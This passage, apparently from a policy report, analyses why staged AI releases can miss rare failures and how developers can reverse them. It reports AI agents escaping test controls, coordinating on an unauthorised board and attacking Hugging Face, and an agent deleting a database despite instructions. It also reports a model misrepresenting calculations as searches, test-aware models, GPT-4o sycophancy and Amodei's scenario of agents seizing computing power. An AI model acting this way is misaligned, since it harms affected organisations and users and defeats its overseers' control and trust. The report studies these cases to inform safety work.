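Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After a million uses without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3 per million, and at that rate a billion uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

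The 3,000 is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. A developer may have other reasons to expect few failures, such as safeguards that withstood a determined attack, but the trial without failures cannot alone rule out 3,000.

The same reasoning applies to the size of each stage in a release. If n uses have produced no failures and the next stage will have m uses, the average number of failures in that stage could be as high as 3m/n. A stage ten times as large as the one before could therefore cause about 30 failures without earlier warning, and a stage a thousand times as large could cause about 3,000. A developer that wanted few surprises would widen access by a modest factor each time and wait for the results before widening it again. Astra's jump from selected organisations to ordinary subscribers must have been far larger.

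No preview can be large enough to find the rarest failures just by waiting for them to occur. A developer would need about 300 million uses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 100 million uses. This figure also assumes that use during the preview resembles use after it.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

An ordinary safety test records whether the model failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a small test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call the chance that a request produces a specified behaviour that request's elicitation probability. A test may count two refused requests as passes even though one has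 an elicitation probability of one in three and the other one in a million.

Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the researchers forecast how high these will go as the number of requests grows. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and note what share S of all requests scores higher than each. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare extremes, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line at the top end:

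log S = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten points by ordinary least squares. To forecast the worst score among n requests, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Because the slope a is negative, the predicted worst score rises with n, by the same amount for each tenfold increase.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They gave the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not had the later stages of training. From sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000.

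The method underestimated in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safe to release. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors averaged less than two percentage points.

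Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n different requests succeeds. Each request has its own success probability p, so they replace (1 − p)^n with the product of the separate (1 − p) terms. That chance could be high even when no single request worked often, so a model that refuses each request nearly every time may still comply with one if somebody keeps asking.

For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence because that took little compute. A smaller check with freely written answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a much lower average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, though the researchers acknowledge that choosing an answer is very different from acting on it.

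Forecasting for a full-scale release would require much more extrapolation. The forecasts covered up to about a thousand times as many requests as the tests, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a factor of a million. The researchers also assumed that requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that nobody adapts to the model's answers. In practice, attackers do adapt, and new abilities attract new kinds of use.

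*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested and extended the method. It applied the method to real prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset of conversations, and measured the chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models tested. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about sixty times too low. Jones and colleagues had found that their forecasts were mostly too high when they erred, but a developer can't count on that with real users' prompts.

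To measure the elicitation probabilities themselves, Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Because sampling this much takes a lot of compute, they also made deliberately unsafe versions of each model, sampled from those, and corrected for the difference. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples but requires access to the weights, which outsiders do not have for most frontier models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that works without the weights.

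### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Records of how people used the previous model also give developers evidence that a preview cannot supply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these records. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

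OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of its forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, since many of the rates had hardly changed. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method's forecast was closer than that assumption in 8 cases out of 11.

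Replaying conversations is much better than guessing, but it cannot find very rare failures. OpenAI estimates that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Behaviour just below that limit would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages. OpenAI notes that a million replayed conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million, so the company still relies on targeted attacks by testers for the most dangerous behaviour.

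The sample leaves out Enterprise and API traffic and conversations with attached files, so this method gives OpenAI good evidence about consumer chat but much less about the business use that a release is supposed to begin with. The researchers separately replayed about 120,000 coding tasks by agents working for OpenAI's own staff. For these, they had a model imitate the files and services the agent would have used, because running an untested agent on live systems could cause the harm they wanted to predict.

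### The variety of settings

A single failure rate hides differences between settings. If a setting accounts for a share w of all uses and the model fails there at rate q, it contributes w × q to the overall rate p, which is the sum of these products over all settings. If a trial includes no uses in a setting, w is zero for that setting and it contributes nothing to the trial's measured failure rate, however long the trial lasts.

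Suppose that one public use in 100,000 occurs in an unusual setting, and that the model fails in 1% of those uses. In a billion public uses, the setting would come up about 10,000 times and the model would fail about 100 times. A preview with banks that never use the model in that setting would not reveal this failure, even if it ran for a year or included many more uses. A tester who thought of the setting would have a 95% chance of seeing the failure within 300 tries, possibly in an afternoon.

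It is hard to anticipate the settings in which a model will be used. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that what a frontier model can do depends on its context, the wording of the prompt, the tools connected to it and the other systems it works with. They found that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot describe its users and purpose briefly, as the developer of a medical device can.

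Angell and colleagues used one model to rephrase harmful requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and making no attempt to trick the model being tested. Some rewordings raised or lowered the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer that tests one version of a question therefore learns little about how the model will answer the thousands of versions the public will type.

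Schwarzer and Niekum show that the method of Jones and colleagues can also produce forecasts that are far too low when the test lacks a rare kind of input that appears after release. In one experiment, an agent had to cross grids, about 0.15% of which were full of traps. A test of 96 grids usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 nearly always contained some. The agent's results on ordinary grids revealed little about how badly it would do on the ones full of traps. If results on common inputs carry almost no information about results on rare ones, no statistical method can use them to predict failures on the rare inputs.

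Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models themselves to fail more predictably, which reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. They tried this only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The training also requires examples of the rare inputs, so it would not help with a setting that nobody had imagined.

Safety tests are an unusual setting, and models can often recognise them. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked which came from tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the traditional tests and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could pass every test and still misbehave with the public. Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem, since the model took them for tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

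There is some evidence that variety matters less between successive ChatGPT models. When Williams and colleagues separated the causes of their errors for GPT-5.4, they found that most of the large errors came from technical differences between the replay and the real service. Changes in what people talked about would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. But this was the same product with largely the same kind of user, and the researchers warn against applying the result to a model with very different abilities.

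### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a fault that got through both tests and a trial with real users. An update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

Before launch, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations of the update's mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally positive. It then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of people using the old one (an A/B test), and the users seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had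 researchers working on related problems.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The numbers were good, and OpenAI launched the update despite these impressions, mainly because of the A/B test. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

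OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had given a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

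Even a trial with real consumers can fail if the developer measures the wrong thing. The fault was obvious within three days of the launch, so it wasn't rare, and too small a test doesn't explain why OpenAI missed it. A larger A/B test would probably have given the same result with more confidence, because a thumbs-up records whether somebody liked a reply, not whether it was good for them.

The variety of uses explains more of it. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that its safety work had not focused primarily on this use. Personal advice therefore had much more weight in real use than in the tests. A model that agrees too readily does little harm to someone checking a recipe, but it can do a lot of harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking their medicine. In its first post, as copied by Longterm Wiki,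 OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week "across every culture and context" and concluded that no single default could suit them all.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests. It also promised that behaviour problems could block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and said it would sometimes add an early trial for volunteers to give direct feedback. These changes address the fault it had just found, and would also help with similar faults if somebody notices that the model feels wrong and the company listens.

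### Small shares of a very large number

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was over a million people a week. A similar share showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and hundreds of thousands showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare and difficult to measure.

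These figures measure the state of the users, not how often the model failed them. Many of these people would have been in distress even without ChatGPT, and the model may have given some of them good advice. Estimating failures would also require the share of such conversations in which the model replied badly.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that the company worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 77% to 91% in tests about suicide and from 27% to 92% in tests about psychosis.

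If the remaining 9% applied to the million users, the model would fail about 100,000 suicidal people a week. The failure rate in ordinary conversations may be much lower, because developers often choose difficult prompts for such tests. It could also be higher in conversations that last for weeks, where the danger may not be visible in any one message. OpenAI has since said that recognising risk that only becomes clear over time is a difficult, long-term challenge.

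The figures do show how easily a small trial can miss a setting that is common in absolute terms. If 100 ordinary consumers joined a week-long preview, the chance that at least one of them had such a conversation would be about 14%. With 1,000 consumers, the chance would be about 78%, but the developer would then be judging the model's conduct from the conversations of one or two people.

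## When wide exposure could cause a catastrophe

A failure that is almost certain to happen somewhere among a billion uses may still do little harm. For wide exposure to cause a catastrophe, four things must be true of the same release:

1. A dangerous fault or capability gets past the developer's tests and safeguards.
2. The model spreads widely before anyone finds the problem.
3. The harm is concentrated in one event, or strikes many systems together, instead of scattering into separate small losses.
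4. Nobody can stop the harm in time.

A catastrophe requires all four conditions, so it is much less likely than a failure. If the conditions were independent and each had a one in ten chance, all four would hold in one of every 10,000 releases on average. But some conditions can make later ones much more likely. For example, a fault subtle enough to escape testers will probably also escape notice for a while after release.

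There is good evidence that tests miss some faults, such as the sycophancy in an update to GPT-4o. But Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the dangerous hacking abilities of Mythos and Astra before the public had access to either model, and relied on safeguards to contain them. In such a case, the tests could miss a gap in the safeguards rather than the capability itself.

Models also spread before people find some of their faults. Even the obvious fault in GPT-4o reached the public before OpenAI recognised it, and a preview as short as Astra's ends before problems that take longer to emerge can appear.

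Whether the harm is concentrated or shared depends on its cause, which could be many small independent failures, the same fault in many systems, a single capable criminal, or agents that act across connected systems. The number of users matters differently in each case.

### Many small harms

In the simplest case, a model harms one person at a time and the harms are unrelated. For example, it gives bad advice about a medicine or helps somebody cheat a pensioner. The total harm grows in proportion to use, so it rises with the number of users.

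Reports of such harms are increasing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a review by Chinese and international experts, cites the OECD's count of AI incidents and hazards reported in the media. The count rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, and the count for 2026 had already passed 4,600 after eight months. It includes deepfake fraud, impersonation and disputes over automated decisions. The reviewers warn that the count depends on press coverage and does not measure how often incidents happen.

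However large the total harm becomes, it accumulates over separate incidents. Suppose a model harms ten people a day on average, each in a separate conversation. A day with 30 or more victims would come about once in four million days. Now suppose the model instead harms nobody on 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 people on the remaining day. The average is still ten a day, but a disaster would happen three or four times a year. A developer cannot tell from an average failure rate which of these patterns to expect.

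Scattered harms can add up to thousands of deaths, as road accidents do, without any single incident meeting California's threshold. Because such harms recur, people also have many chances to notice the problem and respond.

### One fault in many systems

A common-mode failure is one fault that makes many systems fail together because they share a component. The outage of 19 July 2024 is an example, though it came from security software rather than a frontier model. CrowdStrike sells a program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. At 04:09 UTC that day, the company sent out an update to help the program detect new attack techniques, and the computers that received it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

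Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. TechTarget reported that the outage still halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. Microsoft attributed the broad impact to the many companies that use CrowdStrike and run critical services.

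CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault went undetected. In February 2024 the company had added a new kind of detection rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20 of them. Nobody noticed because every test rule accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. The new kind of rule passed the release tests and a stress test, then worked on customers' computers in four updates during March and April. One of the rules sent out on 19 July required a particular value in the 21st field. The program tried to read the missing value, read beyond the end of its data and crashed Windows.

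Months of trouble-free use had therefore provided no evidence about the fault, because it never included the setting that triggered the fault. Adding more customers during those months would not have exposed it, but one test with a specific value in the 21st field would have.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The detection rules, which the company classed as data and not code, went out without these stages. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to send them to a small group of machines first. AI developers can create the same gap because they can still change a model's standing instructions, filters or weights after launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

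A staged rollout would have limited this outage. The affected computers crashed almost at once, so even a short first stage would have revealed the fault. Staging would help less with a fault that only a rare event triggers, since every stage might end before the event occurs.

An AI model would probably fail less uniformly than CrowdStrike's program, which ran the same code on the same faulty data on every affected computer. A language model's answers vary, and customers give it different instructions, so a fault will usually affect only some uses. But a developer can replace a hosted model for all its customers overnight, and if the service stops, they all lose access. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, found in 2025 that generative AI depends on a few suppliers of specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models, according to the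 World Internet Conference. If banks rely on those suppliers for core activities, one disruption could affect many banks at once.

The danger depends less on how many people use a model than on which systems rely on it and whether those systems have a backup. A fault in a model that runs scheduling for a few hundred hospitals could do more damage than the same fault in a chatbot with 100 million users.

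### Whether different models fail together

Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety management goal. Engineers often pursue such goals through redundancy, adding a second system to check the first or take over from it. If companies use models from different developers, a fault in one developer's models should not disrupt every company. This protection is weaker if the models tend to make the same errors.

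*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was about 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions mostly had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models may therefore become less useful as checks on one another as they improve.

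Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since two models with nothing in common could both choose an especially tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match anyway. They scored the excess agreement on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 is the maximum. The excess was 0.167 among the pairs whose writing had the most structure in common and 0.086 among the pairs with the least.

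To measure shared structure, Tieman and Markou compressed the models' answers to open-ended questions, separately and together. Texts with common patterns take less space when compressed together than separately. The researchers also removed the part of the effect that came only from how often each character appeared. Comparing the answers by meaning was less useful because it did not identify which models would fail independently. The study is observational, and the researchers have not shown that a system built from dissimilar models fails less often.

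Programs written by different models also tend to fail the same tests. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. If two programs failed 10 and 20 of 100 tests independently, they would share about two failures (10 × 20 / 100). The actual overlaps were far larger than independent failures would produce.

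The researchers then combined programs by majority vote, an old technique for making software more reliable. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the programs all came from one model, the share fell below 30%, so mixing models helped but did not make their failures independent. Programs written by humans also tend to fail together to some degree, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed decades ago in an experiment that Nogueira and colleagues describe.

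Some results are encouraging. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 difficult science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. Only four of the six were real errors. In one of them, all four models gave an energy per mole where the correct answer was per gram. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), by contrast, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all got the same 6 of 46 science questions wrong, often with confidence. With so few questions, there is only weak evidence that they preferred the same wrong answers.

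*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. That is very high for models from three companies, though some of the answers may have been in the training data. A bank that consulted all three would have got much less extra information from the second and third models than it seemed.

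None of these studies recorded a catastrophe or anything close to one. Two models failing the same exam question does no damage. Shared errors would cause a common-mode disaster only if many systems received the same kind of input at about the same time and acted on the error, with nothing else in place to catch it. The results are more worrying for safeguards that use models to monitor other models, as OpenAI does, because a monitor may miss exactly what the monitored model gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found this problem when they used models to grade other models' answers. The graders gave weaker models too much credit, especially those from the grader's own company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

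### Misuse by one capable person

A model that helped one person make a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe even if few others used it. The uncertain part is whether the model would really give that much help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI models, and the other could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome measured was whether they completed the three central tasks.

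| Result | With AI models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell culture task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The AI models made no significant difference to the main result. But only nine people completed the three central tasks, four with AI and five without, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers later pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of uncertainty from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

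The transcripts suggest that AI did not help more because the models gave good step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often made mistakes in others that required precise technical choices. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did.

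Anthropic's assessment of its newer models is more alarming. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In April, according to the World Internet Conference, an international group of experts warned that progress in tasks such as designing pathogens was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

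These findings can all be true, because Hong and colleagues studied novices using models that are now more than a year old, while Anthropic was describing a much stronger model in the hands of people who already have money and skills. An expert can recognise a model's mistakes and may need help with only one step. The trial is stronger evidence because it measured what people managed to do, but it gives little reassurance about experts or the models of 2026. Both statements also concern models without their safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how much help a member of the public could get from Fable 5.

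The effect of a release on this kind of risk can be written simply. Suppose that k people with access want to carry out an attack, that each would have a chance s of succeeding without the model, and that the model multiplies this chance by r. The expected number of successful attacks is k × s × r, so the model adds

k × s × (r − 1)

The formula depends on k, the number of users who want to do serious harm, and on how much the model helps them, but not on the total number of users. In a preview for vetted companies, k should be close to zero unless somebody steals an account. It rises sharply when anyone can subscribe for $20. Doubling the number of subscribers after that may add few attackers, because those who wanted the model could already get it.

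The number of users matters indirectly, because with more users, more people will look for gaps in the safeguards and can share what they find. The release step that matters most for misuse risk is therefore the move from chosen users to the general public, and the developer needs strong safeguards in place first.

Most recorded misuse is much less serious than a biological weapon. The World Internet Conference finds strong evidence of AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud, but says the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from tests of models' abilities and expert judgement.

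### Agents acting across connected systems

An agent can use one system to reach another, so its first mistake can lead to further damage. According to the World Internet Conference, an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database in July 2025 after the user had asked it to pause changes. The agent was a released product, and the damage affected one company. The platform then separated its customers' live databases from those used for development.

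The more serious incidents of 2026 came from developers' own tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models got around the controls that separated them from the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

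Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers that would help them pass a test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation said the agent he studied had not been trying to break things. An attack that serves an ordinary goal may be harder to foresee than one with a hostile purpose.

OpenAI was slow to recognise the problem even inside its own laboratory. The behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and did not act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned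 it was responsible for the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

Fortune (2026) noted in August that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. So the account of the earlier weeks, when OpenAI could have prevented the attack, comes mainly from OpenAI.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations because the company had set up the test environments wrongly. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

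Anthropic's chief executive accepts that the Hugging Face attack did minimal damage. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for its instructions could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could infect machines and control them together, taking over much of the internet's computing power and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be far above California's threshold.

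Amodei's argument depends on agents becoming more capable while still tending to behave this way. OpenAI's tests support the first part, since Astra scored several times as high as its predecessor on recent browser flaws. The second part is much less certain, because both companies have since changed their training and security. Amodei gives no calculation for the 6 to 12 months or the size of the damage, so his figures are best read as an informed worry. He leads Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he describes his own company's incidents as similar, though less severe.

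The agents in the Hugging Face attack were dangerous because they could hack, had access to outside systems and worked together. One developer ran all of them, so the number of users played no part in the attack.

### Whether public release is the right target

The most serious incidents happened in training, testing or internal use, which is a strong objection to blaming catastrophic risk on release. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that customers never had, running with reduced safeguards. The attack would still have happened if OpenAI had waited another year before releasing anything to the public.

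The objection applies beyond one accident, because developers use their strongest models internally first, sometimes with safeguards off and with powerful tools. Strict rules on release would not change this, and could keep capable models in the laboratory for longer, which has its own dangers. Amodei himself wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies and examine how they train models, as well as the finished products.

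Release can still increase the danger by putting many more copies of the same agents into use. A developer runs them in a limited number of places, while customers connect them to thousands of companies' files, accounts and software. Each customer has to set up permissions, and many will have less expertise than Anthropic, which made mistakes setting up its own test environments. At least one model that breached a real organisation, Mythos 5, also underlies a public product, Fable 5. The deleted database shows that agents can also ignore instructions when customers run them.

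But the evidence does not show that the danger grows in proportion to the number of agents. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were all working on cybersecurity tests, where hacking was part of the task. Customers' agents mostly do other work for different people, so they have fewer reasons and opportunities to cooperate with hundreds of others. They also run with public safeguards, which would have detected the attack according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Those safeguards may still miss a new kind of attack.

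The incidents are therefore good evidence that models with dangerous tendencies can reach the public, but much weaker evidence that those tendencies are most dangerous in public use. Limiting release would address misuse by outsiders and model faults that affect many customers, but it would do little about a model that breaks out of its developer's own tests.

The known incidents may also make customers' agents look safer than they are. OpenAI had extensive records of its own agents and still overlooked the signs for weeks. A company might not realise that its agent had entered somebody else's system, and under a zero-retention agreement the developer might not find out either.

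## Whether a release can be undone

A dangerous release can cause a catastrophe only if nobody stops the harm in time. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can cut off every user within hours, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But somebody has to notice the danger first, and cutting off users does not undo what they have already done with the model.

### Four degrees of reversal

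A developer can restore an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. It can also narrow the release by removing functions or cutting off some users, or withdraw the model. If copies of the weights have left its control, it can try to recall them. Which of these measures will work depends on who has the weights.

| Degree of reversal | Developer controls the weights | Weights are public | Weights are stolen |
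|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring an earlier version | Works for all users at once | Reaches only those who install it | Works for customers, not the thief |
| Narrowing functions or users | Works, unless users get round the limits | Works only on services whose operators cooperate | Works for customers, not the thief |
| Withdrawing the model | Works for all users at once | May stop some new downloads, but existing copies still run | Works for customers, not the thief |
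| Recalling copies of the weights | Possible if a cloud partner agrees to delete its copy | Practically impossible | Practically impossible once the thief has made copies |

Under structured access, a developer doesn't need its users' consent for any of these steps, because every request passes through servers run by the developer or a partner. Tse and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, a corrected version helps only the people who choose to adopt it. Other people can remove a model's safety training with a few harmful examples, and one skilled team can publish the stripped version for everyone to download.

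Some controls remain even then. The largest open models take a lot of computing power to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk. Hosting platforms can check who downloads a model, but the model's restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads an altered copy. The framework therefore puts much of the effort before release, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Users can't reactivate an ability that the model never learned, although they can still supply some of the missing information in a prompt.

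### Plans for correcting a release

The idea of planning for such reversals comes from cybersecurity teams, which prepare for break-ins that their defences fail to prevent. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) applied it to frontier models when most public work on catastrophic risk dealt with tests before release. They argued that tests would miss some dangers and that others would appear only later, as users connected a model to new tools or the developer updated it.

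"Deployment Corrections: An Incident Response Framework for Frontier AI Models" lists five ways a developer can limit or withdraw a model after release. The developer can restrict who uses the model, how often they use it, what functions it has and what purposes it may serve, or shut the model down. The developer can also combine these measures, for example by keeping a model available to hospitals while closing it to everyone else.

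The work has four stages:

1. **Preparation.** The developer decides what evidence will trigger which correction, who may order it and what critical customers will use instead.
2. **Monitoring and analysis.** It keeps testing the model, watches how people use it and sorts real alarms from false ones.
3. **Execution.** It contains the harm, perhaps by closing an account, and then repairs the cause.
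4. **Recovery and follow-up.** It tests the repair, ideally with outsiders, before restoring the model, and works out why its earlier checks failed.

In one example, evidence emerges that somebody is using a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. In response, the developer calls an emergency meeting, restricts the model to approved safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation.

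O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic corrections where people would react too slowly. A filter has to block a pathogen design before the user receives it, because the developer can't take the design back. For unfamiliar dangers, staff need the authority to act without waiting for executives. In another of the paper's invented cases, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m. An automatic limit cuts off most customers. The night team finishes its analysis by 5 a.m. and shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep.

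That fault is unusually easy to notice because at least 15% of the model's answers have nothing to do with the questions. The same limit would not detect a model that gave one criminal a good answer. *Deployment corrections* acknowledges that monitoring produces too much data for staff to read, that frequent false alarms lead them to ignore real ones, and that patient attackers can spread their activity over time. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treated deployment corrections as one layer of defence and noted that these corrections need continuous logging. Developers can log much less for customers with zero data retention.

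Developers now have parts of such a plan. OpenAI's monitor can halt a single agent's task, which is among the narrowest and quickest corrections. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is, which the company is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it.

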